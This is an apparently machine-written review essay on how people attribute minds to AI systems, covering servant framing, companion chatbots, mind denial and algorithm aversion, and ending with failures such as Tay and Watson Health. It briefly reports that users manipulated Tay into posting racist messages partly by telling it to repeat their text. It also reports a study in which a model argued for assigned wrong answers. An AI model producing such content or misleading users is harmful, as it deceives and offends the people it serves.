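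For *Between Women* (1985), the sociologist Judith Rollins studied domestic service around Boston by conducting 40 long interviews and working as a cleaner for ten employers. On her first day in one house, a mother and her teenage son discussed in front of her where he had been the night before and how angry his father was. The boy then asked whether cats took vitamins, and his mother said she didn't think so. Rollins knew that cat vitamins existed but said nothing because she felt nobody expected her to speak.

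Not every employer behaved like this. According to *Examining Roles of Maids, Employers*, a Los Angeles Times review of the book, most of the women Rollins worked for were easy-going, and maids and employers spoke of each other with some understanding. However, the employers she interviewed were volunteers, and 18 of the 20 had a master's degree or a doctorate, so they were not typical.

A family that argues in front of a smart speaker may look much like the family in that kitchen, but Rollins had heard every word, knew the answer to the boy's question and had interests of her own. Human servants undoubtedly had interests, which the people they served often denied. Whether an AI system has any is disputed, so people who ignore a speaker aren't necessarily denying anything about it. The history shows that people can use a skill without recognising the person who has it, but people who use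 software in the same way may not be making the same mistake.

### Should robots be slaves?

In the 1990s the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worked at MIT on a humanoid robot that didn't function. People who saw it kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug it, and she would reply that it wasn't plugged in, as she recalls in an interview with Molinsky in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of a podcast about science fiction.

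*Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, by which Bryson means "servants you own". She thinks that having servants is useful as long as it doesn't dehumanise anyone, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She also argues that people will own robots in any case, because they design and make them and decide, directly or indirectly, what goals they have.

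Bryson expects harm if people regard machines as more than tools. Individuals have limited time for relationships and may waste it on a machine that never argues. Institutions may use machines to escape responsibility. When a tool causes damage, we normally blame the operator or the manufacturer, but an army that describes its robots as making moral decisions can blame the robots. Her more ordinary example is an unstaffed railway station, where nobody can apologise or find a taxi for passengers with a flight to catch if the early Sunday train fails to stop.

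Bryson accepts that human servants had their own goals and desires and deserved to pursue them. She sees this as a reason to prefer robots, since a robot would mind its treatment only if someone had built it to. She therefore argues that builders should make robots to which nobody owes anything. They should avoid human shapes where they can, mass-produce the bodies and back up the memories, so that no one ever hesitates to save a person rather than a robot from a fire.

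Most of Bryson's argument is about what people ought to think, but she also expected that presenting robots as slaves would help most people understand that robots are just machines. That could work only if people took "slave" to mean a piece of property, and many of her readers did not.

Bryson later stopped using the word "slave" for robots. In *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explains that she had assumed everyone agrees humans can't be slaves, so she expected the word to make clear that robots aren't human. She came to think that nobody can use it without invoking its human history. She told Molinsky that readers thought she meant robots could be human and that we should treat them badly anyway. She still holds that we will own whatever we manufacture, and therefore shouldn't manufacture anything it would be wrong to own.

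Calling an AI system a servant or slave may even suggest that it has a mind. According to a World Economic Forum essay (2018), many people assume that AI research aims to create minds, and that minds will want to be free. People who have seen films about robot uprisings may find it easier to imagine resentment in an AI described as a slave than in one compared to a dishwasher.

Another objection is that getting used to commanding servants could harm the people who do it. Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, raised this when Molinsky asked him about the view that robots can be our servants because they aren't conscious. Hampton first said that defenders of slavery had argued similarly, denying that the people they enslaved were human or intelligent. Molinsky objected that robots really aren't human, which is a serious weakness in the comparison. Hampton answered that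 people who treat a thing like a slave will suffer side effects even if robots never become conscious. He offered no measurements, but researchers could test whether people become ruder to waiters after a week of giving orders to a machine.

Casting AI systems as servants might also lead people to misjudge future systems. Bryson responds that nobody should build a robot with interests, but this helps only if every builder follows her advice. If somebody did build one, people used to machine servants might be slow to notice its interests, and its owners would have a financial reason not to investigate.

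*The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) defends using robots as intelligent as humans for unpaid labour, including robots designed to want to serve. Critics typically reply that the same reasoning would allow people to engineer humans who are eager to serve.

In *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora focus on the people whose work machines take over. They argue that people imagine robots and AI as surrogates for enslaved, colonised and servile workers, whose labour allowed others to think of themselves as free. They say the idea of a machine servant preserves an old ideal of service while seeming to remove the victim. It also hides people who still do the work, such as those who complete small online tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which the company advertised as "artificial artificial intelligence". Atanasoski and Vora interpret culture and don't measure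 what users think. If they are right, though, calling software a servant may lower the standing of the workers behind it more than that of the software.

### Servants, friends and partners

The closest test of how a servant role affects people's view of an AI is an experiment on smart speakers. *Effects of Gender and Relationship Type on the Response to Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2019) presented a speaker as either a friend or a servant, and as either male or female. People found the friend warmer than the servant, and the role also affected how much pleasure they took in the speaker. It did not significantly affect how competent the speaker seemed. How humanlike people found the speaker statistically accounted for the whole effect of the role.

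This suggests that people saw the servant as less humanlike than the friend, but we can't tell which role was responsible because there was no speaker without a role. The word "friend" may have raised the ratings while "servant" had no effect. That would fit the results of Chen and colleagues, whose companion video raised perceived mind while their tool video didn't lower it.

A survey of people who already owned such devices also suggests that the friend role matters more. In *Servant by default?*, Tschopp, Gieselmann and Sassenberg (2023) gave 729 frequent users of assistants such as Alexa and Siri a questionnaire designed for relationships between people. The users mostly saw their relationship with the device as one between a master and an assistant, or as an exchange in which each side gives in order to get, and fewer saw the device as a peer.

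How strongly users saw the device as a servant was barely related to how they perceived it. Seeing it as a peer or an exchange partner was a better predictor. If seeing a device as a servant made it seem less humanlike, we would expect users who held this view more strongly to find it less humanlike. The result is less informative if almost everyone saw the device as a subordinate, since users would then differ little.

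Tschopp and colleagues also varied the label given to the system. They expected users who read about a "voice assistant" to see a more hierarchical relationship than those who read about "conversational AI", but the label made no difference. People who give Alexa orders every day probably already have a settled view of their relationship with it, which a label in a questionnaire is unlikely to change.

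Schweitzer, Belk and colleagues (2019), in *Servant, friend or master?*, followed 39 people who used voice controls on their phones for three weeks and found that they formed quite different relationships with the device. According to YouGov's *A study building on anthropomorphism theory probed user interactions with smart devices*, successful interactions seemed to depend on the user feeling superior.

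A servant role may matter more for who gets the credit. People tend to take credit when things go well and to blame someone else when they don't. In a thesis that includes four experiments comparing AI assistants presented as partners or servants, Huang (2021) found that people did this less with a partner. Huang's explanation is that people felt a partner enlarged their own sense of self, so they may have been generous to it because it seemed like part of them, rather than because they recognised its contribution.

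After a failure, however, people were less willing to reuse an AI system cast as a partner, apparently because the failure had made them less confident in their own abilities. A company that wants customers to forgive mistakes might therefore do better to present its system as a servant.

Research on brands suggests that people can think of something as a servant and still respond to it socially. *When Brands Seem Human, Do Humans Act Like Brands?* (Aggarwal and McGill, 2012) reports three studies in which people were led to think of brands as human, either as partners who work with the customer or as servants who work for her. People tended to behave like the partner brands they liked and the servant brands they disliked. With a servant brand they liked, they tended to do the opposite of what it stood for. For instance, someone who likes a carmaker known for safety might take more risks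 if she thinks of it as a servant, because she can rely on the car to keep her safe. Brands that did not seem human had no such effects.

Some people also seem to want a servant that has a mind. In four studies with about 1,100 participants, the marketing researchers Hyeongmin Christian Kim and Thomas Kramer found that materialistic people preferred brands presented as servants. These people liked the feeling of control, which Kim says in a Newswise press release they wouldn't get from an inanimate object such as a rock. If that is right, calling a product a servant might lead some customers to see more of a mind in it.

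None of these experiments shows that a servant role by itself leads people to attribute less mind or standing to an AI system. Kim, Cho and colleagues measured warmth and human-likeness and had no neutral comparison, Huang studied credit and blame, and the brand studies weren't about AI. The experiments with the assistant Corion don't isolate the effect either, because Corion had a boss in every version. A proper test would describe the same system as a servant, a partner, a friend or possibly a coworker, or give it no role, and then ask people what it can plan, what it can feel and whether people can wrong it.

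### Female voices

Apple's Siri used to answer a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could". UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, used this as the title of a 2019 report on digital skills. The report warned that assistants with female voices, which were then the default on most devices, encourage people to see women as obliging helpers who take orders and put up with abuse. This warning is about how people treat women, so it could be right even if nobody thinks Siri has a mind.

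In 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female Siri voice by default and asked them to choose one, and Amazon added a male-sounding voice for Alexa. These changes don't show whether people now think differently about assistants or about women.

Experiments disagree about whether an assistant's gender affects how people see it. Ahn, Kim and Sung's *The effect of gender stereotypes on artificial intelligence recommendations* reports that people rated a male AI agent as more competent and a female one as warmer, in line with familiar stereotypes. Kim, Cho and colleagues found that a speaker's gender made no significant difference to how warm or competent people found it, after controlling for participants' gender. The task may explain the difference, since Ahn and colleagues had the AI recommend products, and people may rely more on stereotypes when judging advice.

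People may also just like female machines more. *People Find It More Comfortable to Talk with Robots That Look Like Women*, a 2022 Asia Business Daily report, describes a study of hotel robots in which participants preferred the female ones. This preference concerns who should serve them and doesn't show how much they thought the robots could feel.

The writer Laurie Penny has suggested that people give robots female names because they don't want to consider the robots' feelings. Bryson agrees with Penny that AI ethics is a feminist issue but rejects the assumption that AI will have feelings to neglect. Penny's idea about how users think is testable, but not with ratings of warmth, because people can find a female assistant warm and still never consider how it might feel.

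## Does depending on an AI system make people see more mind in it or less?

People who depend on an AI system for company may come to see more mind in it, while those who depend on it for work may come to see less. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening would like someone to be there, but managers whose company runs its accounts on the same model would find it awkward if the model had interests. Studies of machines give the first prediction some support, though most of it is correlational. The evidence for the second comes mostly from research on people who eat meat.

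### Loneliness and the wish for company

Epley, Akalis and colleagues tested the first prediction in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (2008). In one study, lonelier people attributed more mind to gadgets. In another, the researchers gave people a personality test and told some of them, regardless of their answers, that they would probably end up alone. This group then reported stronger belief in God, ghosts and other supernatural agents than people told they would have lasting relationships. In a third, people who watched a film clip about isolation described their pets in more humanlike terms than people who watched a frightening clip, so a bad mood alone does not explain the effect.

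Guingrich and Graziano cite this work as evidence that people who expect to end up alone see more mind in AI, but the experiment with the personality test measured belief in supernatural agents, and only the correlational study was about machines. The work is good evidence that loneliness can make people look for minds elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they will see one in a chatbot.

Guingrich and Graziano's own three-week trial suggests that a desire for company may be a more useful measure than loneliness. Among the 78 people who completed the trial with the companion app Replika, wanting company, support or someone to talk to "right now" predicted how humanlike they later found the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40) much better than loneliness at the start did (0.03). One possible reason is that people who have been lonely for a long time often come to distrust others and stop looking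 for company.

The comparison group, who played word games, also attributed some mind to their games, but how much they did so was almost unrelated to how much they wanted company (a correlation of 0.07). This makes it less likely that people who want company just give high ratings to everything. They may see more mind only in things that could plausibly keep them company.

### What companion users say

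In May 2026, Rainie and Husser surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). About 27 percent of the online adults they screened qualified. The table shows how many respondents agreed with each statement about AI, grouped by how many close relationships they reported.

| AI… | 0–2 close relationships | 3–5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
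| Understands me as a person | 55% | 44% | 34% |
| Cares about my well-being | 46% | 36% | 30% |
| Makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 55% | 41% | 36% |
| Has the capacity to think and reason | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Learns from its encounters with me | 74% | 77% | 72% |

People with few close relationships were much more likely to say that AI understands them and cares about them, but only slightly more likely to say that it thinks, and about equally likely to say that it learns. They were also nearly twice as likely to consider AI a friend (44 percent, compared with 23 percent of those with six or more close relationships). This fits Jacobs's finding that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models but not more agency. The answers about moral judgment fit that finding better if morality is grouped with emotions such as pride and guilt, as in one of the later models,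 than if it is treated as part of agency, as in the 2007 study of mind perception.

People with few close relationships aren't necessarily lonely, since someone with two good friends may not want more. The survey also included only people who already used AI for emotional or social purposes, so we can't use it to determine whether people with few friends generally see more mind in AI.

Another question comes closer to measuring dependence. Thirty-eight percent of the users said they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, and the figure was 47 percent among those with the fewest relationships. The published tables don't show whether the users who expect this loss are the same ones who think AI cares about them.

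### Does need come first?

Someone who already thinks a chatbot cares about her has a good reason to confide in it, and may then come to rely on it. Seeing a mind in a chatbot could therefore be a cause of dependence as well as an effect of it.

Banks and Li looked at this second direction in their experiment with the companion Jackie. Before meeting Jackie, participants rated how much agency and experience AI has in general. People who attributed more experience to AI later found it easier to imagine feeling in tune with Jackie, while those who attributed more agency were more likely to think that Jackie could inspire them or improve their lives. Loneliness made almost no difference to these links, which suggests that lonely people are not especially ready to turn signs of a mind into companionship.

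A sense of meaning in life seemed to matter more. The link between seeing agency in AI and thinking that Jackie could improve one's life was stronger among people who already found their lives meaningful. Banks and Li suggest that people who are doing well may be more open to an unusual kind of companion. But this result came from one of eight comparisons and was not statistically significant. Only two of the 46 participants regularly used an AI companion, so the study provides little evidence about people who depend on one.

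In the Replika trial, people reported how much they wanted company before they knew which task they would get, so the chatbot can't have caused those answers. But using a companion may temporarily increase the wish for company. The chatbot and word-game groups started out about the same, but after a week the chatbot group wanted company more (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The groups no longer differed on the last day.

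A favourable view of AI might also lead people to seek company from a chatbot and to see a mind in it. Guingrich and Graziano found that the wish for company still predicted how humanlike the chatbot seemed after they accounted for general attitudes to AI, but this analysis was exploratory. Only random assignment can settle which comes first, as with frequent use and attributed consciousness. Researchers could repeat the 2008 experiment and ask people about a chatbot instead of God.

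### The meat paradox

The second prediction comes from research on the meat paradox, which is that most people dislike cruelty to animals but eat meat. They could resolve the conflict by giving up meat, but it is easier to decide that a cow doesn't have much of a mind. Psychologists call this mind denial, which means attributing less mind to something because recognising its mind would be inconvenient.

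*Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), by Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, reported three studies of mind denial. The first found that people attributed fewer mental capacities to animals they considered suitable to eat. This could mean only that people prefer to eat animals with simpler minds. In the second, meat-eaters read about a cow and a sheep, one of which would graze in a field while the other would be killed for meat. They attributed less mind to the one that would be killed.

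The third study is the best evidence that people deny minds for their own comfort. Participants wrote about how meat is produced. Some expected to eat meat shortly afterwards, and others expected fruit. Those who expected meat lowered their ratings of the animal's mind more. Lowering the ratings was also associated with feeling less bad, as we would expect if people deny minds to relieve their discomfort.

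Some people deny animal minds more strongly than others after a reminder that meat involves animal suffering. In two preregistered studies, with 355 and 251 people, Tan, Bastian and Smillie's *Meating of the Minds* found the strongest denial among people who were more committed to eating meat, less able to manage their emotions, or lower in openness and intellect, a personality trait that includes curiosity about ideas. The theory predicts the result for commitment, because committed meat eaters have more to lose by admitting that animals suffer.

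*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence that people who stop eating meat become more likely to think that animals matter morally, even if they stopped for other reasons. This suggests that the habit affects the belief as well as the reverse. But all of this evidence concerns the benefit people get from animals, which is different from dependence. Most people who enjoy steak could manage without it, whereas a company may be unable to manage without its software.

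### Do people deny the minds of machines they use?

Mind denial toward AI systems at work is a conjecture. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) suggests that people may deny human traits to perfectly humanlike robots because they feel uncomfortable about using them for unpleasant tasks. The theory is harder to apply to today's office software. Most meat-eaters already think that animals can suffer, and this belief conflicts with eating them. But most people think AI systems feel little or nothing, so a manager who uses an invoicing program is unlikely to have a similar conflict to resolve.

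The theory is more plausible for people who use AI at work and already suspect that it feels something. To test it, researchers could recruit such people, tell half of them that their jobs will soon depend on the system, and see whether their ratings of its feelings fall. They would have to ask about agency separately, because people may well attribute more agency to a system they depend on. According to the three-factor theory, people see more mind in things they need to predict, and an accountant who can't finish the month's accounts without a program has a strong reason to predict what it will do.

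*Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (Wang and Krumhuber, 2018) came fairly close to testing whether usefulness leads people to deny that a machine can feel. Wang and Krumhuber described some robots as having a social purpose, such as companionship, and others as having an economic one, and gave no purpose for the rest. People thought the social robots were more capable of emotion than the other two kinds, but no more capable of thought. If usefulness led people to deny feeling, the economic robots should have seemed less emotional than the robots with no stated purpose. Instead, the main difference was that a social purpose made robots seem more emotional, much as calling a smart speaker a friend may have mattered more than calling it a servant.

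Wang and Krumhuber also found that participants saw robots with low economic value as less capable of thought. If mind denial applied to thinking, these robots should have seemed more capable of it, since people have little reason to deny the mind of something that is worth little to them. But the participants only read about the robots, so they had no income to lose by admitting that one had feelings.

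*Moral Concern for AI* describes a game in which 498 Americans interacted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for three rounds. In each round, they could earn a small bonus by harming the model, which made it produce a vivid description of its own suffering, or they could decline and receive an expression of gratitude. They chose harm in an average of 1.4 rounds and became less willing to do so as the game went on, although they generally doubted that AI can suffer.

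*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes an earlier version of the game, in which participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer before and after playing. The average rating rose from 9.5 to 15.1 on a scale where 100 meant a capacity comparable to a human's. On average, then, participants did not deny the AI's feelings, even though denial would have made the bonus easier to take. But ratings may have fallen among those who took the money, and the initial ratings were too low to fall much. Some participants declined the bonus because they thought harming the AI was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character, which doesn't require believing that it suffers.

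Working alongside a humanlike AI might not change people's minds much either. Caviola describes a study in which people imagined a colleague in the year 2200 called Emma, whom they couldn't tell from a human until they learned she was an AI. People saw Emma as only slightly more sentient when they imagined a year of regular contact with her than when they imagined a single video call. However, people are poor at predicting how they will feel, and imagining a colleague for a few minutes is very different from relying on one for a year.

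### Hegel's master and servant

Someone who uses a companion chatbot may have reasons both to see a mind in it and to doubt that it has one. Hegel described a similar problem in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), in his story of a master and a servant. Two people each want the other to acknowledge him as free and independent. They fight, and one gives in to save his life. The winner becomes the master and gets the acknowledgement he wanted. But he now depends for that acknowledgement on a servant he regards as little more than a thing, so it is worth nothing to him.

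A companion user may want her chatbot to like her, but she can often choose its personality, and 35 percent of the users in Rainie and Husser's survey said AI seems to agree with them too much. Its affection will mean more to her if she thinks it has a mind, but she will feel more comfortable rewriting its personality or ignoring it for a week if she thinks it doesn't. Make-believe may help with this conflict, because she can enjoy the chatbot's affection during a conversation and stop thinking about it afterwards.

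Hegel's master and servant are an imperfect comparison for a user and a chatbot. The servant is a person, so the master is wrong to discount his recognition. If a chatbot has no mind, it doesn't recognise its user, so she has no recognition to discount. Hegel's argument is also about what recognition is worth, so it doesn't predict how much mind she will attribute to the chatbot.

Another part of the story applies to machines whether or not they have minds. The servant learns by doing the work, while the master only enjoys the results and becomes less able to do things for himself. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied this to automation in *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015). He argued that the main danger is that we will remain the masters of machines, dependent on technology and out of touch with the work it does for us, rather than that machines will enslave us. An accountant whose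 chatbot has drafted all of her reports for two years may still give the orders but struggle to write one herself.

Coeckelbergh then questioned whether the relation between master and slave is a good way to think about technology, since people also use tools to learn and to do skilled work. We can't tell from his argument whether the accountant will see more or less mind in the chatbot. She might admire it more as her own skill declines, or tell herself that the reports are still her own work.

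### Who has the power?

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a more general account of dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), in which A's dependence on B equals B's power over A. A depends on B more if she badly wants something B can provide, and less if she can get it elsewhere. An accountant who could switch to any of three similar chatbots depends very little on the one she uses. Someone depends much more on an AI companion if it has two years of her conversations and she can't move them to another app.

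Her dependence on her companion doesn't by itself give it power over her. Emerson defined power as the ability to overcome someone's resistance, which makes sense only if the party with the power wants something. A diver depends completely on her oxygen tank, but the tank has no power over her because it doesn't want anything from her. The company that refills the tank does have power over her, since it could charge her whatever it liked.

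In most cases, Emerson's rule describes dependence on the company that owns an AI system. Emerson allowed for groups as well as individuals, so a company fits his account. The company can raise the price, change how the system behaves or withdraw it. The rule would apply to the system itself only if the system had aims of its own and could withhold its help to achieve them.

If a companion chatbot becomes colder after an update, its user may feel that it has lost interest in her, even though a company she never thinks about made the decision. A manager whose software supplier doubles its prices is more likely to blame the supplier, partly because she signed a contract with it. If so, depending on a chatbot for companionship could lead people to attribute the company's decisions to the chatbot. Researchers could test this by describing the same change to all users but telling only some of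 them who made it.

Emerson also noted that people can reduce someone's power over them by caring less about what that person provides. Users who insist that an AI companion is "only a program" might be doing this. It would look like mind denial, but their motive would be to protect themselves from losing the companion, not to feel better about using it.

### Companions and background systems

Long and colleagues predict that economic dependence could lead people to attribute too much mind to digital companions and too little to other systems, such as image generators and trading algorithms. Saying "too much" or "too little" assumes that there is a right answer, but the prediction about what people will attribute doesn't depend on what that answer is. Long and colleagues also expect companies and governments that profit from the less sociable systems to encourage people to see them as mere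 objects. Their main precedent is farming, where they think dependence on animal industries has made people slower to accept evidence that animals matter morally.

The comparison with farming makes the prediction plausible, but it would be hard to confirm by observation, because companions differ from trading algorithms in much more than the kind of dependence they create. They talk, remember personal details and often have a name and a face, all of which could make people see a mind in them. A fairer test would use one chatbot for both purposes, with the same name and conversational style. Half of the participants could rely on it for company and half for paid work, and researchers could compare how much feeling each group attributed to it.

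Caviola expects people to treat some AI systems better than others, much as they look after their pets but give little thought to farm animals. Consumers might pay extra for an assurance that their AI companions are well treated, while ignoring systems that work in the background. Companies could respond by making companions seem happy without changing anything else about them.

Caviola also describes three ways society might respond to AI that seems sentient. Most people might remain sceptical for a long time, partly because recognising AI sentience could raise prices, slow innovation or require people to give up some control over AI. They might gradually accept AI sentience, especially if many have close relationships with AI. Or they might remain divided and confused, perhaps along political lines. In one study Caviola cites, 44 percent of people thought AI could never have feelings, 31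 percent were unsure and 25 percent thought it was possible.

These are only possibilities. Scepticism about AI's feelings is already common among people who have no obvious financial reason for it, so if it persists, that won't show that economic interests are the cause. People who depend on AI economically might also accept that it has feelings and carry on as before. Many meat-eaters believe that animals can suffer, and Caviola points out that people may likewise see AI as sentient without thinking it deserves much moral concern.

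For AI companions, Caviola suggests looking at what people are willing to give up. A user who says that her chatbot suffers may be speaking loosely or playing along. She is more likely to believe it if she pays to relieve its suffering with money she had meant to spend on herself.

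## How do people judge and remember AI systems that failed?

In experiments, people often lose confidence in a machine quickly after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. But they have to notice the mistake, and chatbot users often don't. There is much less evidence about what the public remembers of a failed system years later, and most of it comes from a few famous cases.

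### After a visible mistake

The best-known experiments on this are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants began with 15 practice students and saw how the model's forecasts, their own forecasts or both compared with the true results. Others skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

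Among people who saw both sets of practice forecasts, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and their own by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. The same happened when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, although their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

Across the five studies, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and his colleagues also found the effect when they looked only at people who had seen the model do better, though it was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison.

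Participants seemed to lose more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than in themselves after seeing their own. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after seeing their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Vanity doesn't fully explain this, because people also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

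### Why do other experiments find the opposite?

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the original work on "algorithm aversion" chose the model more often than the human if they had seen no forecasts. Participants lost trust in the model after they saw it perform. Many later papers cite the work as showing that people dislike algorithms in general, which is what the name suggests.

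Logg and her co-authors found a preference for algorithms in most of their own experiments. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.) On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would have moved to 174 on the algorithm's advice and to 177 on other people's.

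Logg and colleagues' participants decided how much to trust the algorithm without first learning whether it was right, which probably explains much of the difference between their results and those of Dietvorst and colleagues. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports that experiments with this design rarely find aversion. These experiments also compare two outside advisers, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues mostly had people choose between the model and themselves. When Logg and colleagues offered people that choice, the preference for algorithms weakened.

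Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, found that people were put off more by mistakes that even those with little expertise confidently recognise than by equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot. This was true whether the adviser was a statistical model or a language model. People avoided a human adviser who made a blatant mistake in much the same way, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply hold machines to a higher standard.

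When people judge machines more harshly than they judge humans, one reason may be that they don't expect machines to improve. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes. Telling people an algorithm could learn made them less averse to it. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed formula but often wrong for software its maker keeps updating.

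People may also tolerate an imperfect machine much better if they can step in when they think it is wrong. In a later experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey told 288 people that a model for predicting school test results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and on average they changed the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles.

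People may resist an AI system they have never seen make a mistake, because of the kind of task it does. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

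Objections of this kind may soften when people see what a system produces. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which 72 percent of people did not favour AI advice on an ethical dilemma when asked in the abstract, compared with 53 percent of those who read a human answer and an AI answer and knew which was which. People seem to think less of a system after seeing it make obvious errors, and more of it after seeing answers that are better than they expected.

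On average, people's aversion to AI is small and seems to be shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments and found a slight aversion (*d* = −0.21), which was close to zero in the most recent years. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people judged whether answers to economics questions were correct. Some participants believed the answers came from economists, and others believed they came from chatbots.

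### Mistakes that people don't notice

Participants in the forecasting experiments saw the true result next to every forecast, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a rash usually isn't shown the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters. Their participants answered 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them by text with an adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

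In the first four conversations of one experiment, a language model argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure about. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model talked 67 percent out of the right answer if it had been right before, and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Among those who were not told the correct answers, the model's record made no clear difference. It persuaded 38 percent of those it had advised well and 48 percent of those it had advised badly.

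Participants mostly trusted the model from the start and lost trust if they saw it fail, as in the 2015 studies, but they didn't abandon it. In another experiment, all participants learned the correct answers, and some had a human adviser instead of the language model. In the last conversation, a model that had been wrong half of the time still persuaded 55 percent of people, slightly more than the 51 percent persuaded by a human adviser who had always been right. A model that had always been right persuaded 90 percent.

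A perfect record therefore helped the language model much more than it helped the humans, whose figure after a mixed record was 45 percent. People may have given the human advisers little credit for being right because they wrote much shorter messages and sometimes couldn't explain even a correct answer, so the difference isn't necessarily a double standard. Participants did not know whether their adviser was human. About half of those with a human adviser guessed that it was an AI, and they were no more or less likely to be persuaded than the rest.

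People also found it hard to say why a model kept failing. Those whose adviser had been wrong in all four early conversations noticed that it was unreliable, but they thought it was about as likely that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9 out of 7) as that it had made errors (5.7). The accountant who says her chatbot "lied" has even less information, because nobody will tell her afterwards why it cited a court ruling that doesn't exist.

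Even users who know about such errors often keep using the systems. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how hallucinations, or confidently stated falsehoods, had affected their trust in language models. Forty-nine percent said not at all, 20 percent reported a small loss and 31 percent a significant one. One said the experience had made them suspicious, "but I still don't use ChatGPT any less". People can lose trust in a system without using it less, and this study measured only what they said about their trust.

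### From private errors to public failures

Most people who know about a famous AI failure never used the system. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people took an error by one AI system as a sign that others were unreliable too, apparently because they see AI as inflexible and unable to learn. A well-known failure might therefore damage the reputation of systems that have little in common with the one that failed.

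Nobody seems to have measured whether any particular failure did so. The histories of Tay, Watson Health and Sydney can show how people retell a failure, but not how common each kind of retelling is. All three are famous, so they provide no evidence about the many failed products that everyone has forgotten.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that talked like a young American and learned from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they typed, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research organisation, apologised two days later. He wrote that the company took "full responsibility" for not foreseeing the problem, but also that Tay had been the target of a "coordinated attack".

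In his account, Microsoft had left a vulnerability that other people exploited. The Verge's headline said that Twitter had taught the chatbot to be racist, which made Tay sound like a young person led astray by others. Gina Neff and Peter Nagy studied what Twitter users wrote about Tay at the time and found that some saw it as a victim corrupted by other people, while others saw it as a threat. Their study provides systematic evidence of the immediate reaction, but not of how people remember Tay now.

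Later accounts mostly use Tay as a joke about the internet or as a warning to developers who let a system learn from the public. They usually focus on Tay and portray its users as villains and Microsoft as a careless parent. Few people treated Tay's shutdown as a loss, though some used a hashtag calling for "justice for Tay".

### Watson Health

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* IBM then promoted the technology for medicine and set up a business called Watson Health in 2015. Its best-known product, Watson for Oncology, suggested treatments for cancer patients and was trained with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York.

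The problems became public slowly. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, shelved a separate Watson project after spending about $62 million, according to a university audit. The audit examined contracts and spending and did not assess the technology. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. IBM replied that it had kept improving the product in response to feedback. When IBM agreed to sell much of Watson Health to an investment firm in 2022, it presented the sale as a way to concentrate on cloud computing and AI.

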